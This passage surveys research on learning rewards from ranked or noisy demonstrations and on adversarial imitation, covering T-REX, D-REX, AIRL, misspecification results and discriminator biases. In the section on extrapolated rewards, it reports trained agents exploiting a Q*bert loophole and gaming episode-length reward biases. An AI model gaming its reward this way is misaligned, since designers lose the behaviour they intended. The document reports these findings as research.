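The methods described so far select or combine behaviour that someone has already shown. A learner could outperform every demonstration if its reward function gave higher values to behaviour better than any demonstrated. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns such a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best.

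A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and its total over a trajectory is that trajectory's predicted return. For a worse trajectory i and a better one j, with predicted returns Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the loss is

−ln [ exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)) ].

The loss is 0.69 if the two predictions are equal, 0.13 if the better trajectory leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training therefore pushes the predictions into the same order as the ranking. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is tied to the demonstrator's level because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, which training on rankings doesn't do. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour in Ng and Russell's formulation, but it can't explain a ranking because it gives every trajectory the same return.

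Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX learns a reward function from thousands of pairs of short clips cut from them. It then trains a policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner doesn't need the demonstrators' actions.

Suppose a driver records laps at 20, 30 and 40 km/h and ranks the faster laps higher. The network may learn a reward that increases with speed, and reinforcement learning may then produce a policy that drives at 60 km/h. But a reward that rises up to 40 km/h and falls afterwards fits the ranking just as well. T-REX assumes that whatever distinguishes the better demonstrations from the worse ones will also distinguish a still better policy from the best demonstration.

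A person's ranking is extra information about the task, though it is much easier to provide than a reward function. In most of the T-REX experiments, the rankings came from the true game scores, so they were more accurate than a person's would usually be.

### Ranking by added noise

Brown and colleagues later found a way to create the rankings automatically. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

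1. Train a behavioural clone on unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise, replacing its action with a random one with probability ε.
3. Rank the trajectories with less noise above those with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a policy on it.

The method needs no human rankings, but it assumes that the clone is better than a random policy and gets steadily worse as noise increases. The noisy driver's clone meets both conditions. It takes A on 70% of trips without noise, 60% with ε = 0.5 and 50% with ε = 1, and its return falls from 8.8 to 8.4 and then 8. Trips by A are more common in the higher-ranked sets, so the learned reward favours A and the final policy always takes it.

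D-REX ranks the mistaken driver's clones in the wrong order. This driver's return of 6.8 is lower than the 8 that a random policy gets, so adding noise improves the clone, but D-REX ranks the noisier versions as worse. The learned reward is then higher for B, and the final policy returns 6. Even a demonstrator who beats a random policy overall can have a consistent bad habit. Noise would disrupt that habit, so D-REX would learn to reward it.

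### When improvement is certain

Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Let the learned reward be a weighted sum of features, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1, and let it differ from the true reward by at most e in any state. The learner is certain to beat the average demonstration if

best possible return − average return of the demonstrations > g + 2e/(1 − γ),

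where g is the largest difference between the learner's and the optimal policy's expected total for any one feature.

This follows from comparing the learner with the optimal policy. Their returns under the learned reward differ by at most g. The error in the reward is at most e at every step, so after discounting it can shift each policy's return by at most e/(1 − γ). In the worst case it shifts the two returns in opposite directions, which gives the factor of 2. The learner can therefore fall short of the optimum by at most the right-hand side, and if the demonstrations fall short by more, the learner beats them.

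With γ = 0.9, e = 0.05 and g = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The learner is then certain to beat a demonstrator whose average is 2 below the optimum, but might not beat one who is only 1 below. Worse demonstrators leave more room for error, provided the learner can still infer an accurate reward from them.

The condition is difficult to use in practice because e is the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration reaches, and measuring it requires the true reward. Rankings help reduce this error. In an idealised analysis, each random, correct comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons rule out about 99%. But D-REX compares only the clone and noisier versions of it, so its comparisons are not random and give little direct evidence about behaviour better than the demonstrator's.

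### Results on games and simulated robots

The T-REX experiments used partly trained agents as demonstrators for eight Atari games. The table's last column shows whether the learned reward also gave accurate predictions for play much better than the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Accurate beyond the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
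| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Less so |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Less so |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Less so |

T-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, at every level of demonstrator skill tested. When the HalfCheetah demonstrator could only crawl, T-REX learned to crawl faster but not to run. But on the four-legged Ant, even with the better of two sets of demonstrations, the robot trained by T-REX travelled 7 units, compared with 55 in the best demonstration.

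T-REX had mixed results when trained on recordings of novice human players' games, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best human game in *Q\*bert*, *Space Invaders* and *Video Pinball*, scoring 20,000 against 4,210 in *Video Pinball*. It lost in *Ms Pacman* and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0 and the best novice game scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues note that these two games, like *Hero*, involve mazes and several competing objectives.

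In another test, paid online workers watched pairs of videos to rank the agents' play. T-REX then beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In *Enduro*, the workers' majority choices were right only 59% of the time, and T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks without human rankings, again with partly trained agents as demonstrators. The scores are the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. On the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also tested a policy trained with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game, and the table includes its scores.

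| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for staying in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The reward for staying in the game contains no information from the demonstrations, but training on it beat the best demonstration in three games. Beating a weak demonstrator at Atari is therefore not strong evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's aim. D-REX's scores in *Enduro* and *Seaquest* are better evidence, because a player can prolong those games by doing nothing. On Hopper, GAIL scored 2,700 and beat both D-REX and the best demonstration, possibly because its reward also favours staying upright.

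D-REX also needed some help from its designers on Atari games, where the learner would otherwise sometimes stay on the start screen indefinitely to collect small positive rewards. To prevent this, they added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last, which they acknowledge gives the method some knowledge of the task.

### Are extrapolated rewards least reliable where they matter most?

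A common objection to these methods is that the reward network is trained only on behaviour at or below the demonstrator's level, but must predict reward accurately for better behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it searches for states with high predicted reward, and so tends to find states where the prediction is too high.

The T-REX results partly answer the objection. In five of the eight games, the learned reward remained accurate for play that scored well above the demonstrations, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in all five. But the accuracy check used play from agents trained on the true score. Those agents weren't trained to maximise the learned reward, so the check can miss errors that a learner trained on it would exploit.

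The other three games show how a learned reward can extrapolate poorly. In *Pong*, it favoured long games without a clear win or loss, although T-REX still did slightly better than the demonstrations. In *Hero*, T-REX scored nothing. In *Q\*bert*, T-REX found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX scored highly in the same game by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both *Q\*bert* policies succeeded by the game's score, but they might not satisfy a designer who wanted the game played as intended.

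The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, but in practice the problem is serious because a designer without the true reward can't check in advance whether a task will turn out like *Breakout* or like *Hero*. Collecting more comparisons as the learner improves would provide evidence about its new behaviour. An earlier method that did this scored 35,000 on *Hero*, where T-REX scored 0, but it used about 3,400 comparisons generated from the true score and started from far better demonstrations. The best of these scored 99,320, so the method still fell well short of its demonstrator.

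## Whether human behaviour reveals the reward behind it

A learned reward can be wrong even for behaviour that the recordings cover, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and recordings from a second environment can remove some of the rest. A harder problem arises when nobody knows how the demonstrator's mistakes relate to their goals.

### Rewards that fit the same demonstrations

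Excluding the reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, does little to identify the demonstrator's reward. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others explains the behaviour perfectly, but it only restates what the demonstrator did.

Potential-based shaping produces rewards that are harder to recognise as wrong. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

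r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. Each step adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it again. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which the policy can't affect.

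The driver in the earlier example turns left at a junction and reaches the station in 10 minutes, while the right-hand road takes 14. In this version, the left-hand road crosses a bridge after 4 minutes, and the reward is minus the number of minutes. In the table, the bridge has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
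|---|---|---|
| Junction to bridge | −4 | −4 + 5 = 1 |
| Bridge to station | −6 | −6 − 5 = −11 |
| Junction to station by the right-hand road | −14 | −14 |

Both rewards total −10 for the left-hand road and −14 for the right-hand one, so we can't tell them apart from any recording of this driver. But they can lead to different behaviour if the council closes the bridge, so that a left turn takes 4 minutes and brings the car back to the junction. Under the true reward, the learner turns right. If it stored the shaped reward as a score for each state and action, a left turn at the junction still earns 1 point, so the learner turns left again and again.

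### What a known noise model adds

Random mistakes can make a reward easier to infer, provided we know what form they take. A driver who always takes route A over route B reveals only that A is at least as good as B. The noisy driver, who takes A 7 times in 10, also reveals something about the size of the gap in reward. If the driver chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(reward/T), where the temperature T measures the noise, the gap is T · ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85T. A learner that knew T was 4.72 would infer the true gap of 4 points.

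For longer tasks, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown. They assume that the demonstrator maximises return plus T times the entropy of the policy. A reward then explains the policy if and only if it has the form

r(s, a) = T · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the possible next states).

Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, including the entropy bonus. Every choice of v gives a reward that fits the observed behaviour, so one number per state remains free. A map with 1,000 road segments and three turns from each has 3,000 rewards to infer. The three turn probabilities from each segment sum to 1, so observing them gives only 2,000 independent numbers and leaves 1,000 unknown.

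The underlying difficulty is separating an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. Suppose people can decline a job, for a reward of 0, or accept it, for a reward of y now and z one step later. With T = 1, the log-odds of accepting are y + γz. A person with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 accepts 69% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.8. This person may enjoy the work and get nothing later (y = 0.8, z = 0), or dislike the work but want the pay (y = −1, z = 2). If a less patient person with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 accepts half the time, then y + 0.5z = 0, and only the second explanation fits both people.

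Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two such demonstrators are not enough. The ambiguity remains if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward in both.

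The answer is also sensitive to error when the demonstrators' discount factors are close. If the discount factors in the job example were 0.9 and 0.89, we would find z by dividing the difference in log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.05 in that difference would change z by 5. It is also hard to find two people known to share a reward but differ in patience. One demonstrator in one environment can be enough if the task has a deadline, because the demonstrator's choices change as time runs out. This requires a reward that stays the same over time, a known reward at the end and sufficiently varied actions.

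### AIRL and rewards that transfer

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, tries to remove unwanted shaping using one demonstrator in one environment. GAIL's discriminator ends up at 1/2 everywhere, so it leaves no reward to transfer. AIRL avoids the problem by building the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)].

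The learner's reward is the log ratio, ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a | s). Maximising it is the same as maximising total f plus the policy's entropy. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is still 1/2, but that now requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s). For the noisy driver at the fork, f ends up as ln 0.7 for A and ln 0.3 for B, so A still scores higher.

By itself, this f would transfer badly, because it scores each action by how often the demonstrator chose it in the training environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

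f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Since g depends only on the state, it can't reward a left turn itself. The value of what comes later goes into h, which the learner discards when it moves to a new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

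A robot that moves to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step breaks the last condition, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every black one leaves the robot's best policy unchanged, since the changes cancel over successive steps. If the robot could later stand still, however, the altered reward would encourage it to wait on a white square. Letting the demonstrator stand still would link the two colours and remove the ambiguity.

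Cao and colleagues object that the linking condition does not say precisely which actions the demonstrator needs. If the only action leads at random to any state, all the states are linked, but the behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. They show that linking is necessary and sufficient in deterministic environments. In random ones, they also require each state to offer at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states. They also note that some policies cannot be explained by any state-only reward.

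Fu and colleagues tested transfer with demonstrators trained on the true reward. In random environments with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL did only slightly better than a random policy after the dynamics changed. In a maze whose walls moved between training and testing, the state-only version was the only method that consistently reached the goal.

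A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to run forwards. The researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn the robot around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130. GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged, scored −59. That comparison favours AIRL, because its policy was retrained on the damaged body, but a rival reward-learning method that also retrained scored no better than −43. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so AIRL's reward captured the general aim but produced less than half the achievable score.

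Making the reward depend only on the state can also reduce performance in the original environment. On the HalfCheetah robot without transfer, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 1,811 for the demonstrator. A state-only reward can't directly favour one action over another, for example by penalising effort.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the conditions for reward transfer depend on the environment and on the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy, and proposes a hybrid framework to improve transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the same issue using random matrix theory.

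### When the mistakes are consistent

The guarantees above assume that the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. This assumption fails for the mistaken driver, whose errors come from a false belief. Using a standard noise model, the learner infers that B is better. If it then optimises the inferred reward, it gets a return of 6, less than the 6.8 it would get by copying the driver.

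More recordings make this worse, because the learner becomes almost certain of the wrong reward. If A is at least as good as B, the noise model can get no closer to the driver's behaviour than a 50:50 split. When the driver goes by A on 2 of 10 trips, the data are about 7 times as likely under a model in which B is better. After 100 trips in the same proportion, they are more than 200 million times as likely.

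In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved how far a demonstrator can depart from the Boltzmann-rational model before a learner using that model goes wrong. The model makes an action's probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how consistent the demonstrator is and Q is the best return available after the action. Assuming the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, the learner will infer a reward with the correct optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often in every state. The pattern of mistakes doesn't otherwise matter. The noisy driver meets this condition, but the mistaken driver does not. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is always optimal has no such tolerance for error.

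Even two standard noise models can lead to opposite conclusions. At the junction described earlier, a right turn leads to a route with a reward of 1, and a left turn leads to a choice of two routes with a reward of 0.5 each. A driver who follows the maximum-entropy model turns left 55% of the time, because there are two routes that way. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would take this as evidence that left is better, so it would turn left every time and get 0.5 instead of 1.

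No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards, which is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the rankings are reversed. They prove that under any continuous model of choice, including the two above, rewards that are almost as far apart as possible can produce almost identical policies.

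At the fork with T = 1, a driver who gains 0.01 more from A takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who gains 0.01 more from B takes A 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is nearly the same, but their rewards rank the routes in opposite orders. If the driver's noise level is known to be this low, choosing the wrong route loses only 0.01 points. But an inattentive driver can split trips almost evenly even when one route is much better, and then the same error loses many more points.

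The same paper shows that a slightly wrong discount factor can be just as harmful. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the demonstrator's is 0.98. The learner can't exclude rewards that differ by shaping with 0.99, which adds 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s). We can rewrite this as

[0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless to someone with a discount factor of 0.98, but the last term is a real reward for reaching s′. If the potential at s′ is 1,000, the error adds 10 points of reward. A small error in the assumed dynamics can have a similar effect. In 2022, Skalse and Abate suggested that nearly correct parameters would presumably give similar policies, but their later theorems rule out any general guarantee.

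These are worst-case results, and a learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the problems, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. They also note that their distance is strict, and a weaker one might allow some guarantees.

### Can a learner infer the biases too?

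Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support the obvious remedy, which is to infer both the reward and how the demonstrator makes mistakes. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and so includes all of the person's biases. The table shows four such pairs for a driver who always takes B.

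| Reward | Planner | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Chooses the best route, but has a false belief about A | B |
| B is better | Chooses the best route | B |
| Both are equal | Takes B whatever the reward | B |
| A is better | Chooses the worst route | B |

The same construction works for a policy that covers every situation, so for any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Recordings from more environments can't resolve this ambiguity, because a planner can be defined to reproduce whatever the person does in those environments too. Such recordings can resolve the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied, because they assumed a known planner.

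A learner with no information about the planner therefore can't guarantee a loss below half of the worst loss any policy could suffer. At the fork, the best it can do is toss a coin, which on average loses half the difference in reward between the routes.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Their argument has three steps:

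1. Any pair that explains the behaviour also gives a program for the behaviour itself, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A short addition to a program for the behaviour produces an absurd pair, such as a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs this behaviour. Absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.
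3. A sensible pair has to include details of human bias that the behaviour doesn't settle, such as which choices count as mistakes and how serious they are. It is therefore likely to be more complex.

They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the length of the program. If "wants A and plans well" explains some behaviour, then "wants to avoid A and plans as badly as possible" explains it almost as simply, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

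The first two steps are proofs that assume a reasonable programming language. The third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument for another answer. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair alone is enough to show that simplicity cannot identify the true reward.

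People do infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. A learner would need some of these too, and it can't get them just by watching people.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano makes a related argument about learners meant to outperform people. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he considers finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants a wide-open problem.

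Better prediction helps only up to a point. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the person, the learner has to decide which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and prediction accuracy can't determine this. At the fork, a model in which the driver prefers B and a model in which the driver wrongly believes B is faster can predict exactly the same trips and differ only in what they imply a better driver would do.

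Christiano accepts that simple noise models can work in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they can work for designing a city or running a company. The example of the mistaken driver shows that these models can fail even for route choice if the demonstrator has a consistent false belief, although such beliefs are easier to detect when someone can time the journeys.

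### Where the missing information could come from

A learner can get evidence about a person's biases from tasks where it already knows the person's goal. Suppose researchers pay the mistaken driver for every minute saved, and the driver still takes B on 80% of trips. The learner can then infer that this driver misjudges the routes. It can allow for that on unpaid trips too, but only by assuming that the driver makes the same misjudgement there. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early method of this kind, which learns a planner from examples. Another version starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this version promising, but it assumes that people are close to noisily rational.

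Designers can also limit which rewards the learner considers. In Syed and Schapire's game, the designer states in advance which features are good. If the only feature is time saved, no allowed reward makes B the better route, so the learner takes A every time and gets a return of 10, even when it learns from the mistaken driver. If the designer adds scenery as a second good feature, and B is more scenic, no policy beats the driver on both. The learner then matches the driver's return of 6.8, which is still better than the 6 that comes from trusting the noise model. The method relies on the designer to supply part of the goal, so it fails if the designer leaves out something the driver cares about, such as the school on route A.

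Other kinds of feedback can correct some mistakes that behaviour can't. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with other data, and the rankings used by T-REX are one example. If we ask the mistaken driver to rank the routes before setting out, they will answer from the same false belief, but a driver who has just seen both journey times will probably prefer A. Feedback on outcomes can therefore correct a mistaken belief about how to reach a goal. The learner must still assume that the person's answers reflect what they want, and it will be misled again if the person judges the outcome badly.

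Finally, a learner may not need the whole reward, depending on its task. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches a demonstrator's return without finding the true weights, and at the fork a greedy learner needs to know only which route is better. Skalse and Abate similarly treat an accurate reward as essential for understanding what someone wants but not for imitating them. The learner can match the mistaken driver on familiar roads without any reward, but to beat that driver it has to rank A above B, the opposite of what the driver's behaviour suggests. If the roads change, it also has to know how much the driver values time compared with everything else that differs between the new routes.

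## Whether the discriminator rewards the task or the demonstrator's habits

Adversarial imitation gets its reward from a discriminator trained only to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, so it doesn't need a model of the demonstrator's goals or mistakes. The discriminator can use any difference between the two behaviours, whether or not that difference matters for the task.

### Rewards from an irrelevant difference

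Suppose a person records demonstrations of lifting a block on a bright morning, and the robot practises in the evening. The best possible discriminator can tell the robot's images from the person's by brightness alone. It outputs D = 0 for all the robot's images, so GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is 0 whatever the robot does, whether it lifts the block or knocks it over.

A real discriminator outputs small probabilities instead of zeros, but the effect is similar. Suppose that in equal light, the log-odds that an image came from the person are +1 if the gripper holds the block and −1 if it doesn't. GAIL's rewards are then 1.31 and 0.31. If dim light lowers the log-odds by 8, the rewards fall to 0.0009 and 0.0001, and the benefit of holding the block shrinks by a factor of more than 1,000. The log-ratio reward equals the log-odds, so holding the block would still add 2. But a discriminator that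 can already sort the images by brightness gains almost nothing from learning about the gripper, so in practice this difference may disappear too.

The discriminator can also use arm pose and timing to tell the learner from the demonstrator. A person steering a robot arm may hold its elbow in an unusual position or pause before a grasp. For this reason, the discriminator in the hybrid-reward experiments on a simulated arm received only information about the objects. The problem tends to get worse as the learner improves, because once the robot lifts a block as the person does, only irrelevant differences remain.

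The recordings don't show which differences between the learner and the demonstrator are irrelevant to the task. Someone who always picks up a mug by its handle may do so out of habit or because the mug is hot.

### How a discriminator memorised the table

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that this happens even in a controlled simulation. For each task, people steered a simulated robot arm through 100 demonstrations. The discriminator received camera images but not the person's actions.

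In one task, the robot had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay on the table. The extra blocks made little difference to behavioural cloning, but every version of GAIL did worse with them. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations, which was enough to tell the demonstrator's episodes from the robot's.

Two further tests support this explanation. When the robot's practice episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the person from the robot, and GAIL did much better. The researchers also recorded 25 new demonstrations that were not used to train the discriminator. It scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, which means it classified the new ones as the robot's.

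Their remedy, TRAIL, requires the designer to choose some images from the person and some from the robot that show no task behaviour. Only irrelevant features can distinguish these two sets. By default, TRAIL uses the first 10 frames of each episode, before much has happened. The discriminator then maximises

G(all images) − G(task-free images),

where G adds up ln D over the person's images and ln(1 − D) over the robot's. The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the task-free images correctly.

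If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for one of the person's opening frames and 0.1 for one of the robot's, G for this pair is 2 ln 0.9, or −0.21. If it outputs 0.5 for both, G is −1.39. Since the objective subtracts G, it rises by 1.18 when the discriminator no longer tells the two frames apart. Without the cut-off, swapping the labels could raise the objective even more, but the discriminator would still be relying on the irrelevant clue.

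TRAIL also ends a practice episode early if the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for 10 steps in a row. Successful behaviour then rarely appears in the robot's data, so the discriminator continues to associate success with the human demonstrator. This departs from strict matching, because the reward for success no longer falls as the robot succeeds more often. The early stopping may help explain why TRAIL scored higher than its demonstrators on lifting with the extra blocks.

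TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on all four of the main manipulation tasks, which included stacking and insertion. Standard GAIL failed, and cloning partly solved only the lifting task. GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL and failed completely at insertion.

All these discriminators also trained on images with random changes to brightness, cropping and rotation. The table shows approximate scores, out of 200, with and without these changes.

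| Task | Method | Altered images | Original images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Neither the constraint nor the altered images worked alone when the extra blocks were on the table. The constraint also requires images without task behaviour. Opening frames show lighting, colours and starting positions, but not a habit that appears later, such as a pause before grasping.

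### Rewards for a longer or shorter episode

The formula that turns D into a reward can itself make some behaviours score higher than others. Suppose a robot can end an episode by pressing a button, which takes three steps, or by breaking it, which takes one. It can also wait until the time limit of ten steps. The table shows the total undiscounted reward from an untrained discriminator that always outputs 0.5.

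| Behaviour | −ln(1 − D) | ln D |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button in three steps | 2.08 | −2.08 |
| Wait for all ten steps | 6.93 | −6.93 |
| Break the button at the first step | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The always-positive reward favours waiting, and the always-negative one favours breaking the button. The log ratio is 0 in every case here.

Training the discriminator doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose the demonstrator always presses the button in three steps. The learner does the same in half its episodes, and in the other half it reaches the third state and stays there for the last eight of ten steps. A fully trained discriminator that takes only the states as input outputs 0.68 for the first two states and 0.33 for the third. With the reward −ln(1 − D), an episode in which the learner presses the button earns 2.7 in total, and one in which it waits earns 5.4.

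In the correction by Kostrikov and colleagues, the discriminator also learns a reward for the state after the episode ends. They mark this state with an extra input, which is 1 after the end and 0 before, and set this state's other inputs to 0.

In the example, this state can fill the rest of the ten steps. The demonstrator spends 7 steps there and the learner an average of 3.5, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10 per step. Pressing the button now earns 9.3, while waiting earns 3.0. The untrained discriminator now gives the same total reward whatever the episode length, because every episode has ten rewarded steps.

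*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in practice. With positive rewards, GAIL always ran to the time limit and never learned the task. Negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes.

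These biases can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that differ only in whether each step gives a reward of +1 or −1. A method biased towards long episodes does well on the +1 task and badly on the −1 task.

Another solution is to make every episode the same length. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this because the end of an episode can reveal information about the task even when the learner can't see the reward. In its robot simulations, falling incurred a penalty instead of ending the episode. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot that has fallen over may not be able to continue.

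### Half a million imitators

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared over 50 design choices by training more than 500,000 agents. Its ten tasks combined eight simulated environments with demonstrations from trained policies or people. Only two tasks used human demonstrations, and in these a five-fingered hand had to open a door or hammer a nail.

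Most agents received a random combination of settings. The researchers judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. This is roughly the score an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random attempts at setting the other options.

One of the most important choices was how to rescale the networks' inputs. It often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the best option varied by task. Algorithms that reuse earlier attempts needed much less practice. Regularisation, which limits how closely the discriminator can fit its data, mattered mainly on harder tasks, and standard methods such as dropout often worked as well as those designed for adversarial training.

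The study also confirmed the effect of episode endings. Without the extra end state, the reward −ln(1 − D) did much better than the others in tasks with variable episode lengths, but adding that state removed the advantage. Longer episodes tended to go with better behaviour in these tasks, so much of the apparent success came from rewarding the learner for staying in the episode.

Some of the best choices changed when the demonstrations came from people.

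| Choice | Trained policy as demonstrator | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Best imitation reward | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| Showing actions to the discriminator | Usually helps | Hurts |
| Regularising the discriminator | Helps less | Helps more |
| Size of the discriminator's hidden layer | Matters little unless very small | Smaller is better |

The last two rows suggest that human recordings contain more quirks for a discriminator to memorise. Orsini and colleagues concluded that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tested only on synthetic data may perform poorly on human data. Results from two tasks show that the best settings can change, but not which settings suit human data in general. The task score was also an imperfect measure. People may have stopped before the door was fully open, and some hammering demonstrations scored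 so low that they were probably failures.

### Pauses, styles and memory

Human pauses make it easier for the discriminator to tell the demonstrator from the learner. Suppose a person thinks for 40 steps before reaching for a door handle, so the recordings contain 40 idle actions and one useful one in that state. A robot that reaches for the handle immediately never idles there, so a discriminator that sees the state and action can identify idling as human. The imitation reward then encourages hesitation. A clone that always takes the most common action would never reach for the handle.

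A memoryless policy also differs from the person in its pauses, which may have the same average length but vary much more in length. People differ from one another, and each person varies from one attempt to the next. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes the human recordings in robomimic, a widely used robotics benchmark, as inconsistent, of varying quality and sometimes dependent on earlier events.

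In the study by Orsini and colleagues, people also decided when they had finished, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. Some demonstrations were longer than that. The learner therefore had to move at a different speed from the person or do something after finishing that the person never did. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is why including actions in the discriminator's input hurt performance.

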